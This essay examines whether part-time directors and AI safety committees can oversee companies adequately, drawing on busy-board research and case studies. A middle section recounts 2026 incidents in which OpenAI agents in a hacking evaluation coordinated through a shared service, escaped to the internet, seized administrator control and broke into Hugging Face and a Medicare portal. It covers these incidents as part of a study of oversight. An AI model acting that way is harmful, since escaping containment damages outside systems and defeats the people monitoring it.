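Much of the disagreement about established companies comes from how studies measure busyness. In 1993 the outside directors of Gannett, a newspaper company, held an average of 3.4 seats each, but one person held nine of the 17 seats and only two of the five directors were busy. At Clorox, which makes household products, the average was 2.7, but half of the directors were busy. Fich and Shivdasani go by the share of directors who are busy, so they count Clorox's board as busy and Gannett's as not. When they used averages instead, they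 too found no significant link with company value.

The research also followed the same companies for several years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as history or products. But the differences it found are small. A fall of 0.04 in the market-to-book ratio is about what earlier research associated with adding a ninth director to a board of eight.

Their result on chief executives is more striking and more directly concerns the job of outside directors. When a company's return on assets fell by 50% relative to its industry, the chance that the board would force out the chief executive rose by 3.5 percentage points if the board was not busy, but by only 0.6 points if it was. The result rests on very few cases, because the sample contains just 58 forced departures and only about a fifth of the boards were busy.

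Share prices suggest that a board's first busy director may be worth more than later ones. Ferris and colleagues found that when a company with no busy directors appointed one, its shares rose by 2.1% over two days, after adjusting for market movements. Fich and Shivdasani calculated from the same data that shares fell by 1.2% when the company already had a busy director. Their calculation assumes that the 41 first appointments are part of a larger group of 84, but Ferris and colleagues describe the 84 as companies that already had busy directors. If that description is right, shares rose slightly in those cases too. Fich and Shivdasani have better evidence from 106 cases of their own, in which a new appointment left a director with three or more seats. Shares in the companies the director already served fell by about 1% on average.

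Ferris and colleagues also examined whether busy directors avoided work. At large companies, busy directors sat on committees that met a total of 6.4 times a year, compared with 5.4 for other outside directors. This suggests that busy directors don't avoid committees, though they may still prepare less.

In the same data, busy directors received about $44,000 a year in cash, roughly a third of it from fees of about $1,000 a meeting. Meeting fees give directors a reason to attend, but not to prepare. Anthropic pays its trustees a flat annual fee, which doesn't give them that incentive to attend. The figures can't show whether meeting fees improve attendance, because the companies that pay more may differ in other ways.

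### Why young companies may benefit

Newly listed companies often choose busy directors. In a 2011 draft of their study, Field and colleagues found that 49% of newly listed companies with venture capital backing had busy boards. They argue that a young company needs advice and introductions more than someone to check on its managers. They quote an executive whose director sat on 19 other boards. The executive valued a 20-minute conversation with him more than hours with a less experienced mentor.

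The advantage extended to all but the most established companies and was smallest among the very largest, which probably need more monitoring than advice. Bilney's summary for investment analysts, *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013), adds that the number of busy directors on these boards fell after listing, which is consistent with companies' needs changing as they mature.

Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It has just listed, but it is already very large, and the argument for having outside directors and trustees is that they can check the company rather than introduce it to customers. In that respect it is closer to the largest companies in the sample than to a typical new listing.

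Abuzov (2024), in *Busy Venture Capitalists and Investment Performance*, found that start-ups were 9% less likely to go public or be bought if their venture capital investor had chosen them while busy taking another company public. The effect was stronger when the investor's workload was heavier or there was less information about the start-up. The study concerns how investors choose companies, not how they oversee them, but it suggests that experienced people make worse judgements when they are short of time.

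### Same director, different workload

To separate the effects of a director's workload from those of her ability, researchers look for events that change her workload but not her ability, such as deaths, mergers and illnesses.

*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) uses directors' deaths to test whether extra work on one board hurts the other companies a director oversees. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla sit on the board of company A, and Ana and Ben are both on its audit committee. Ana also sits on the board of company B, and Carla on the board of company C. When Ben dies, Ana has to take on some of his committee work, but Carla does not. If workload matters, B's shares should fall relative to C's. Ana and Carla both have several seats and both have lost a colleague, so neither their reputations nor the shock of the death should explain the difference.

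The study covers 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007 and 2,551 companies like B or C. After sudden deaths, shares fell by 1.55% at companies like B and did not change significantly at companies like C. The fall was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee and when the surviving director had more seats. Companies like B later reported less reliable earnings and let their chief executives extract more from the company, both of which are consistent with weaker oversight.

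The size of the fall is harder to believe, because it implies that a $5 billion company would lose about $78 million in market value when one of its directors had extra committee work elsewhere. Investors may have overreacted, or the estimate may be too high. The later decline in reported results is a useful check because it doesn't depend on investors' first reaction.

Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, studied how companies perform after their directors lose seats on other boards. When one company buys another, most directors of the acquired company lose their seats. Hauser tested whether performance improved at other companies where those directors served, which had no part in the merger. A director losing one seat elsewhere was associated with a rise in return on assets of about 0.3%, or nearly $6 million in operating income for the median company.

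Hauser tested whether the gains came from freed time or from some other effect of the merger, such as what the director learned from it. The gains were greatest when the lost board was far away, which fits a saving in travel time, and there is no obvious reason why a director would learn more from a distant merger. He found no similar improvement after withdrawn bids, which left directors in their seats. Directors who lost a seat were about 4% more likely to join a committee on each of their remaining boards, which suggests that they used some of the freed time there.

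Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the analysis on a longer sample and confirmed the result. The gains were larger when the lost seat was in a different industry. This may be because a seat in the same industry teaches a director things she can use on her other boards, so losing it saves her time but also removes a source of useful knowledge.

Brown, Dai and Zur (2018), in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, found similar evidence about contacts. A director's remaining companies gained nothing, or even lost, when she gave up a seat on a well-connected board. Such a seat can therefore take up a director's time and still benefit her other companies.

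### Illnesses, awards and trouble elsewhere

The studies of deaths and mergers cover only directors with at least two seats. *How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) also includes directors with only one, because anyone can fall ill or win a major award. It combines these personal events with events such as a takeover, a fraud investigation or the departure of a chief executive at other companies where the director had an important role. The paper counts a director as distracted if such events covered most of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter of it for an illness or injury.

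By this definition, about 22% of independent directors at 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies were distracted in a typical year between 2000 and 2013. A typical increase in the share of distracted directors (one standard deviation) reduced a company's return on assets, which is its profit relative to its assets, by 2.9%, for example from 10% to about 9.7%. Market value also fell, and companies made less profitable acquisitions.

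Trouble at another company might be a sign that the director is bad at the job, so Masulis and Zhang repeated the analysis using only personal events and events unrelated to poor performance. They got consistent results.

Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted director sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions suffered mainly when the director had experience with them. Other directors did not fully make up for the loss, even though most boards have about ten people. Masulis and Zhang suggest that distracted directors come to rely more on what management tells them because they no longer have time to find things out for themselves.

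Attendance figures would not show most of this. Distracted directors were only 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of board meetings, the threshold at which a listed company must name them. If Anthropic names no one when it publishes its first attendance figures in 2027, that will therefore be weak evidence that its directors had enough time.

Wang Renjie and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director attention and firm value*, found similar results using shocks to unrelated industries where directors held other seats. But Ljungqvist and Raff found that extra work at one company led directors to monitor their other companies more when the two roles helped each other, and less when they interfered with each other.

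These results deserve more weight than the simple comparisons, but the studies by Hauser, by Masulis and Zhang, and by Falato and colleagues all drew on the same group of about 1,500 American companies. Sanders (2015), in *Distracted Directors*, notes that the study of deaths used this group. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had covered different countries or kinds of organisation.

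### Directors with a full-time job

Very few of the people who oversee AI companies are busy by the usual definition. Fich and Shivdasani counted only seats at publicly traded companies, so a seat at OpenAI would not count. Like the EU's limit, this count would reflect little of Zico Kolter's university job or Vas Narasimhan's work running Novartis. Nicole Seligman was no longer an executive when she joined OpenAI, but she would have counted as busy because she held three seats at public companies.

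Research on serving executives is a better comparison for several of the others. W. P. Carey School of Business' *When asking a busy person can backfire* describes a study of 8,169 executives who sat on other companies' boards between 1996 and 2016. The researchers treated an executive as distracted when her employer's shares were among the worst-performing fifth. In those years, executives were more likely to miss the other companies' board meetings. At the average company with a distracted executive on its board, return on assets fell by 2.7% and market value by about 6%, compared with similar companies.

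That 6% is a large effect for one director, and I'd be inclined to treat it as an upper estimate.

The same economic conditions may hurt both an executive's employer and the company she helps to oversee, which would make distraction look more harmful than it is. But the basic pattern is to be expected of people who put their main job first.

Narasimhan's availability to Anthropic therefore depends partly on how Novartis is doing, which neither his number of board seats nor the days he has promised would show.

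These studies measure what happens when a director's workload changes, so they can't show how much oversight OpenAI loses because Kolter also has a permanent job as a professor. He already had that job when he joined the board, and he may have arranged his teaching and research around his board role. The studies are more informative about years when his other job becomes unusually demanding.

### Banks

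Banks are a useful comparison because researchers have measured their risk as well as their profits. Elyasiani and Zhang (2015), in *Bank holding company performance, risk, and "busy" board of directors*, found that banks with busier boards performed better and were less risky, including on measures of credit and default risk. An earlier version of the paper, under the same title, gives the study period as 2001 to 2010, which includes the financial crisis.

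They used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrument affects how many seats directors hold, and affects the bank's results only through those seats. If it also affects the results in some other way, the method can give a misleading answer, and researchers can rarely rule this out completely.

Other research on banks has found the opposite, that risk rises as directors hold more outside appointments. Although it controls for other influences on risk, it compares banks as they are, so selection could explain the result. Elyasiani and Zhang's method is better suited to this problem, but neither finding rests on the kind of clear change in workload that makes the studies of deaths and mergers persuasive.

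Kress (2017) argues in *Board to Death* that directors of the largest American financial institutions are too busy to do their jobs well. Many have full-time executive positions, and most sit on at least one other company's board. Kress accepts that outside work brings knowledge and contacts, but he worries that overloaded directors could contribute to another financial crisis. Average results from mostly ordinary years can neither confirm nor rule out that risk.

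Related seats may be less of a burden. Adams and Mehran (2008) studied banks over 34 years and found that adding directors who also sat on subsidiaries' boards may raise a bank's value as it becomes more complex. This gives some support to the EU's practice of counting related seats as one, and to OpenAI's decision to put most of the same people on both of its boards. But a director who sits on both boards may find it harder to take a fresh view of one board's decisions when serving on the other.

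### What carries over to AI companies

Profit is an awkward measure of a safety committee's success. If the SSC spent more time on a model and delayed it for a month, OpenAI's profits might fall because the committee had done its job. That would count as poor oversight in a study that used return on assets. The findings on accounting quality and firing chief executives are more relevant, because they concern how willing directors are to check and confront managers.

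Disasters are also too rare for this kind of research to reveal much about them. Fich and Shivdasani had 3,366 annual observations, about 21% of them from companies with busy boards. If one company in 1,000 had a disaster each year, and a busy board doubled that risk, their sample would contain an average of 1.4 disasters at companies with busy boards, compared with 0.7 if busyness made no difference. That difference is too small to detect reliably, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than companies in that sample.

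Fraud is more common than disaster, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is linked to directors holding many seats. In a study of 133 companies that investors had sued, Ferris and colleagues found no link between the number of board seats directors held and lawsuits for securities fraud. An earlier study by Beasley, which Fich and Shivdasani cite, found that accounting fraud was more likely when outside directors held more seats. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of fraud because investors sometimes sue companies that have done nothing wrong, and they never discover some frauds.

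Distracted directors may also have a different effect at an AI company. Wang Renjie and Verwijmeren found that managers became less active when their directors were distracted. At a frontier AI developer, the greater worry is that managers would move too quickly while nobody was checking.

The evidence about how directors behave carries over best to AI companies. Directors are slightly more likely to join committees after losing a seat elsewhere, and colleagues don't fully replace a distracted director's expertise. That matters for the SSC, which has only two AI researchers. If one of them were ill or overwhelmed by other work, the remaining members could still vote but would find it harder to judge a disputed evaluation.

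The size of a committee affects how often distracted members would be a problem. If committee members were distracted as often as the directors in Masulis and Zhang's sample, and independently of one another, a committee of two, like Anthropic's safety and risk committee, would have at least one distracted member in 39% of years and two in about 5%. A committee of five would have at least one in 71% of years, but a distracted majority in only 7%. All five would be distracted only about once in 2,000 years, so the larger committee would nearly always have someone with time to act.

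It is generous to assume that directors' distractions are independent. Masulis and Zhang excluded events at companies with major economic links to the one they were studying, to isolate the effect of distraction. An AI incident could create such links. If an OpenAI model attacked banks' computer systems, Robin Vince would have to deal with it as chief executive of BNY at the same time as OpenAI's board needed him. Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, sells AI products and might face urgent questions from its own customers. Studies of unrelated events would therefore underestimate how many directors such an incident could occupy at once.

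## Case reports of boards that learned too late

Averages across thousands of companies are of little use for studying rare disasters, but the inquiry that follows one often establishes what the directors knew and when. In most of the cases below, people inside the company had seen a warning that the outside directors had not. More time would have helped some of these directors, but mainly if they had spent it with staff instead of in longer board meetings.

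### Lehman Brothers, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008 after heavy losses on property. Its board's finance and risk committee met twice in 2006 and twice in 2007, according to the bank's proxy statements. If the meetings had been evenly spaced, the average wait for the next one would have been three months.

More meetings would have solved only part of the problem. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, reported in 2010 that the stress tests behind the board's risk reports left out Lehman's commercial property investments. A committee that met monthly would have had more chances to ask what the tests covered. But Valukas also found that managers, without telling the directors, had used an accounting device called Repo 105 to take about $50 billion off the balance sheet at the end of each of the first two quarters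 of 2008. He found no claim worth pursuing against the outside directors.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued the directors for failing in their *Caremark* duty to set up a reporting system, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. The court had to take the stockholders' allegations as true at that stage, and no trial tested them. The directors settled that November without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

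According to those allegations, which drew on Boeing's own board papers, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The full board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no rule about which safety problems to report upwards. The board held its first call about the first crash 25 days afterwards and made attendance optional. It formally discussed the crash at its regular December meeting, about seven weeks after the crash.

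Even if Boeing's directors had worked twice as many hours before the first crash, they would still have heard little about safety, because they would have spent the extra hours on the same agenda. They then had 132 days before the second crash, enough time even for part-time directors to question engineers and ask whether the aircraft should keep flying. The court thought it reasonable to infer that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem.

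Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee, by contrast, met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's proxy statement. The bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

The Federal Reserve's review, published the following month, blamed the bank's managers and directors, as well as its own supervisors. Managers' updates did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems to the board until November 2022. When a model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, managers changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, so some of the extra meetings presumably made up for the vacancy. But the review also faulted the directors for not holding managers to account. In May 2022, ten months before the failure, supervisors had told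 the bank that its board's oversight was deficient. The directors therefore knew something was wrong and had plenty of meetings in which to deal with it.

### How OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was then one of six outside directors on a board of nine. In an interview on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she said that nobody had told the board in advance and that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter.

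Another of those directors, Shivon Zilis, later gave a similar account under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Neither witness is neutral, since Toner voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But they agree on the main point, and Zilis would have risked perjury by inventing it.

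Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. The managers also had a reasonable excuse for not treating the launch as a board matter, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and already offered similar underlying technology to software developers. Reporting every such product to the board would have kept it very busy. Still, an email to nine people would have taken a few minutes, and the launch turned out to be the most important in the company's history.

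### The disputed safety approvals

Toner's more serious complaint was that on several occasions Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

*The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, describes two cases. Both involve a safety board, separate from the board of directors, that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. The directors asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after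 a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it during the meeting.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) recounts a related incident. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony concerns what Altman told a senior manager, so it doesn't prove that he misled the directors. But it makes their complaint more believable, because she saw the process up close and wanted Altman to stay as chief executive.

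The outside directors learned much of what they knew from two executives. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified in October 2025 that he had sent the three remaining outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever used disappearing emails because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to stop the discussions.

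On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and Altman returned after what Fortune (2025) calls a "chaotic week". Murati testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

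### OpenAI's reply, and whether more time would have helped

In May 2024, former OpenAI directors Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that Altman had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols" (Observer, *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman*, 2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after Altman's removal, replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims.

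They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers dealt with the particular safety approvals. The summary is also more compatible with Toner's account than the argument over it suggests, because a breakdown in trust is roughly what she describes. A board that can't trust what it hears about safety has a safety problem even if no product is dangerous yet. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that didn't settle the matter either,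 because the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original non-profit form.

OpenAI has not published how often the 2022–2023 board met. If Hagey's account of the corridor conversation is right, the directors would have learned nothing about what happened in India from another six hours in the boardroom, but they might have from another day talking to staff. More time would also have let them prepare for the reaction to Altman's removal. But they would still have had to rely for evidence on a few executives, at least one of whom feared that Altman would shut the discussions down.

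Adam D'Angelo, the only member of that board to stay on after Altman's return, joined the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI set it up in 2024.

### Eight weeks of warnings in 2026

An attack in summer 2026 tested that committee. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were running as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives a detailed timeline and shows how far up the company each warning went.

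| Date, 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service | Not stated |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in that service to reach the internet | An internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm | Responders trace it to the hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
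| 4–5 July | The service fails, and it emerges that agents had taken administrator control | Responders take the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | Not stated |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out by another route and break into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | No sign that anyone made the connection |
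| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and traces the attack to its agents | Security staff, who inform Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | The SSC, which OpenAI says it is regularly briefing |

Early in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The news is therefore unlikely to have reached a committee of outside directors above them. In its report, published on 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

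The first public evidence that the SSC knew about the problem dates from 21 July, eight weeks after an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet. If the committee met about every 51 days, as bank boards appear to, it probably met during those weeks without anyone in the room knowing.

More time would not have helped directors once the attack had begun. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. OpenAI had a much better opportunity to act between 5 and 7 July, when it knew that agents had taken control of an internal service and had to decide when to restart the evaluations.

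If OpenAI had had a rule that only the SSC could restart an evaluation after a break-in of that kind, the directors would have needed to find several hours around the Independence Day weekend. Spare time would then have mattered more than perfect attendance at scheduled meetings. But OpenAI has described no such rule, and without one the members might have heard nothing even if they were free all weekend.

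A committee that followed only planned releases would also have missed the model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) described that model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

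So at least a month passed before the company knew about the problem, and at least ten more days before it told the government. The SSC could have done little about the first delay, since nobody had found the problem yet, but it could have shortened the second by asking when the company would tell the government.

The SSC also had the power to block the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI published its argument that the model was safe enough to release, and it released the model that month. By then the company knew about the Medicare access. A committee deciding whether OpenAI could contain its agents should have had that information, but there is no public record of when the SSC learned of the incident.

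### The pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, then allowed this work to resume case by case. It also paused a late stage of training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities.

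OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and argued that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

Neither post mentions the SSC. Both describe the decisions as the company's own, without saying who made them or whether the committee approved the restart. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI slowing down for safety. The committee may have been closely involved, but the posts do not show whether OpenAI's outside overseers had any role.

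OpenAI also changed its monitoring system, which now alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This should prevent a repeat of the mistake of 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue. The system does not alert the SSC. Directors don't need to hear about every alarm, but someone has to decide which ones they do hear about, and OpenAI's description of the system leaves that open.

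In late September the company again halted some training. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the halt was temporary, affected some of the company's most advanced models, and followed recent security concerns.

### The shelved model

On 28 September, news came that OpenAI would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

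The decision could reflect well on the SSC, on the managers, or on both. The committee may have refused its approval. It may have asked questions the managers could not answer, which Zico Kolter, its chair, said had caused many earlier delays. Or the managers may have dropped the model before the committee had to decide. The public explanation came from a manager. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

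If the managers acted alone, the decision is evidence that OpenAI's testing works, but it gives the public no evidence about part-time oversight. Kolter's two formal requests for delay can't provide that evidence, because he testified about them in a case that ended in May.

### What the SSC was told and what it decided

OpenAI has made three statements about the SSC's part in the Hugging Face case. In a post on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effect on research. On 24 July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the attack. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the committee and with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of staff.

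All three concern what happened after the attack. OpenAI has not said when it first told the committee, whether any member had heard about the alarm of 27 June, or how often the committee met that summer. It also has not attributed any decision to the committee, including whether to stop or restart work, approve Astra or shelve its successor. Regular briefings are better than none, but a committee can be briefed every day without making any decisions.

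The committee's usual source of technical evidence may also have been changing at the time. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* reported the company had disbanded the team in July, but that OpenAI disputes this and insists the team remains. Even a reorganisation that kept everyone employed could have changed who prepared the committee's papers in the month when it most needed them.

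OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of this private. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and managers may speak less freely to a committee that publishes everything they say. Neither reason applies to meeting dates or to a bare statement that the committee approved a restart.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September, after the worst of these events. He was encouraged that the other members were taking the risks seriously, but he argued that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet apply that standard to the committee's performance that summer.

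### Three dismissed employees write to the committee

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR had examined the attack for OpenAI.

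*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the SSC and two other oversight bodies, gives their account. They deny leaking a story about new model designs to the press and believe that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They add that company policy on the investigation was still being written as they worked, and that Korbak tried to follow it as it stood. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox after the IT department failed to remove her access. According to the letter, she reported it within minutes.

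The letter also says that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch bad behaviour. He had discussed this with board members and senior executives and understood that senior people supported it. Part-time directors depend on such direct contact with staff, as the corridor conversation of 2022 shows. The three warn that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak up, which would cut directors off from what those colleagues know.

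They make three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside assessors lasting access similar to an employee's.
- It should not go ahead with developments that make its most advanced models harder to monitor.
- It should protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and set clear rules for how they may work together.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes. It denied that it had dismissed them, or had ever dismissed anyone, for raising concerns. It agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole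 industry and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It named the first four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI suspected the three of revealing internal model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had set their messages with that person to disappear. This makes the company's suspicion understandable but doesn't show what the messages contained. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni recalls being told in his exit call that he had spoken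 too much to outside safety organisations.

The SSC oversees both security and safety, so it is well placed to find out whether the three leaked model designs, which would be a security failure, or whether OpenAI punished them for working with safety groups, which would be a safety failure. A member could read the investigation file, interview the three and question the managers who dismissed them. That might take several days, far longer than reading a four-page letter, so the committee would need members with time to spare.

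OpenAI's reply came from its research leaders, although the letter was addressed to the people who oversee them. The SSC has not publicly said whether it knew of the dismissals beforehand, looked into them afterwards or answered the letter.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | How often the overseers met | Main cause | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | Risk committee: twice a year | Lack of time and withheld information | Partly: more chances to question the stress tests |
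| Boeing | First regular meeting about seven weeks after the first crash | Missing reporting lines, then deference to management | Only if directors had spent it on safety |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Risk committee: 18 times in 2022 | Deference to management, made worse by poor reports | Probably not |
| OpenAI's board, 2022–2023 | Not public | Withheld information, which OpenAI disputes | Somewhat, through more contact with staff |
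| OpenAI's SSC, 2026 | Not public | Missing reporting lines | Probably not before 20 July; unknown afterwards |

Lack of time was a main cause only at Lehman, and even there it was not the only one. But it may have contributed to some of the other causes. A director with two days a quarter for a company is more likely to accept a manager's summary, and less likely to notice that nobody ever reports on safety. Boeing's directors could have created a safety committee at any time, but did so only after the second crash. Setting up a reporting line takes a few days of attention and then saves directors time for years.

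It is harder to say whether anyone withheld information from the SSC in 2026, but nothing in the public record suggests that managers deliberately hid the warnings of May and June. The responders seem not to have understood what they had found, and rules about what to report upwards work poorly when staff don't recognise what is worth reporting. The committee might have learned more by regularly reading a sample of the alarms staff had closed, including some that looked unimportant.

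All five cases are here because something went wrong, so they can't show how often part-time boards succeed. Nearly every large American company has a board made up mostly of part-time outsiders. Suppose 1,000 companies had part-time boards and ten of the companies failed. Someone who read only the ten inquiries would find a part-time board in every one and might blame the arrangement, although the 990 companies that didn't fail had part-time boards too.

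Successes are also harder to find, because nobody holds an inquiry when a director asks a good question and managers fix the problem. Kolter's committee may have had such successes when it delayed models, but the public doesn't know what was wrong with those models.

Hindsight makes the failures look easier to prevent than they were. The people who responded on 27 June had presumably dealt with many alarms that turned out not to matter, and they did not know that this one would.

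## What staff, advisers and full-time roles would add

A part-time safety committee could follow a frontier AI company far more closely if it had its own full-time staff, at a cost of perhaps $10 million a year. Staff would add hours, find out things that managers had not passed on, and be able to raise an alarm when every committee member was busy elsewhere, but they would not replace the members' judgment. Full-time directors, internal auditors and outside evaluators fill different gaps, and each adds someone the overseers must depend on.

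### Part-time bodies with staff or advisers

Sir David Walker recommended dedicated support for British bank directors who wanted advice beyond the normal board papers. He set no headcount or budget, so a bank could comply by lending its directors an employee whose career depended on the managers.

American audit committees have a stronger right. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee may hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee considers appropriate. The committee also appoints the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. Managers therefore can't refuse the committee a budget for advice, but its members still have to notice when they need it.

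Anthropic's audit committee gained this right when the company listed in November. Compensation committees at most listed companies have a similar one. Vas Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's compensation committee and on its safety and risk committee, so he may have a firmer legal claim to advice about executives' pay than about Claude's safety. Anthropic could give the safety and risk committee the same right in its charter, but no law requires it to.

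The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, is the closest precedent for part-time members who judge the technical work of full-time insiders. Four of its nine members come from outside the Bank. They work about three days a week, or roughly 135 days a year, nearly five times the average that directors of euro-area banks declare. In 1999 the external members argued that they needed their own researchers, and the Bank set up a unit of economists for them, about two per member. External members can now commission analysis that the governor has not requested.

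External members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee disagree with the majority more often than insiders, as Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in *Insiders and outsiders at the Bank of England* (2003). The economists who support them may be part of the reason, but external members also come from different careers and don't work for the governor. The economists are Bank employees, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Rate-setters also know their meeting dates long in advance, whereas a safety committee can't know when incidents will happen.

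Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to press reports, its members commit about 15 hours a week, and a full-time staff sorts the appeals and does the research. By the end of 2021 the board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases. Its part-time members could not have handled that volume unless someone else read most of the appeals. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board in 2019, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta can't take back money it has paid in, but it decides whether to pay more.

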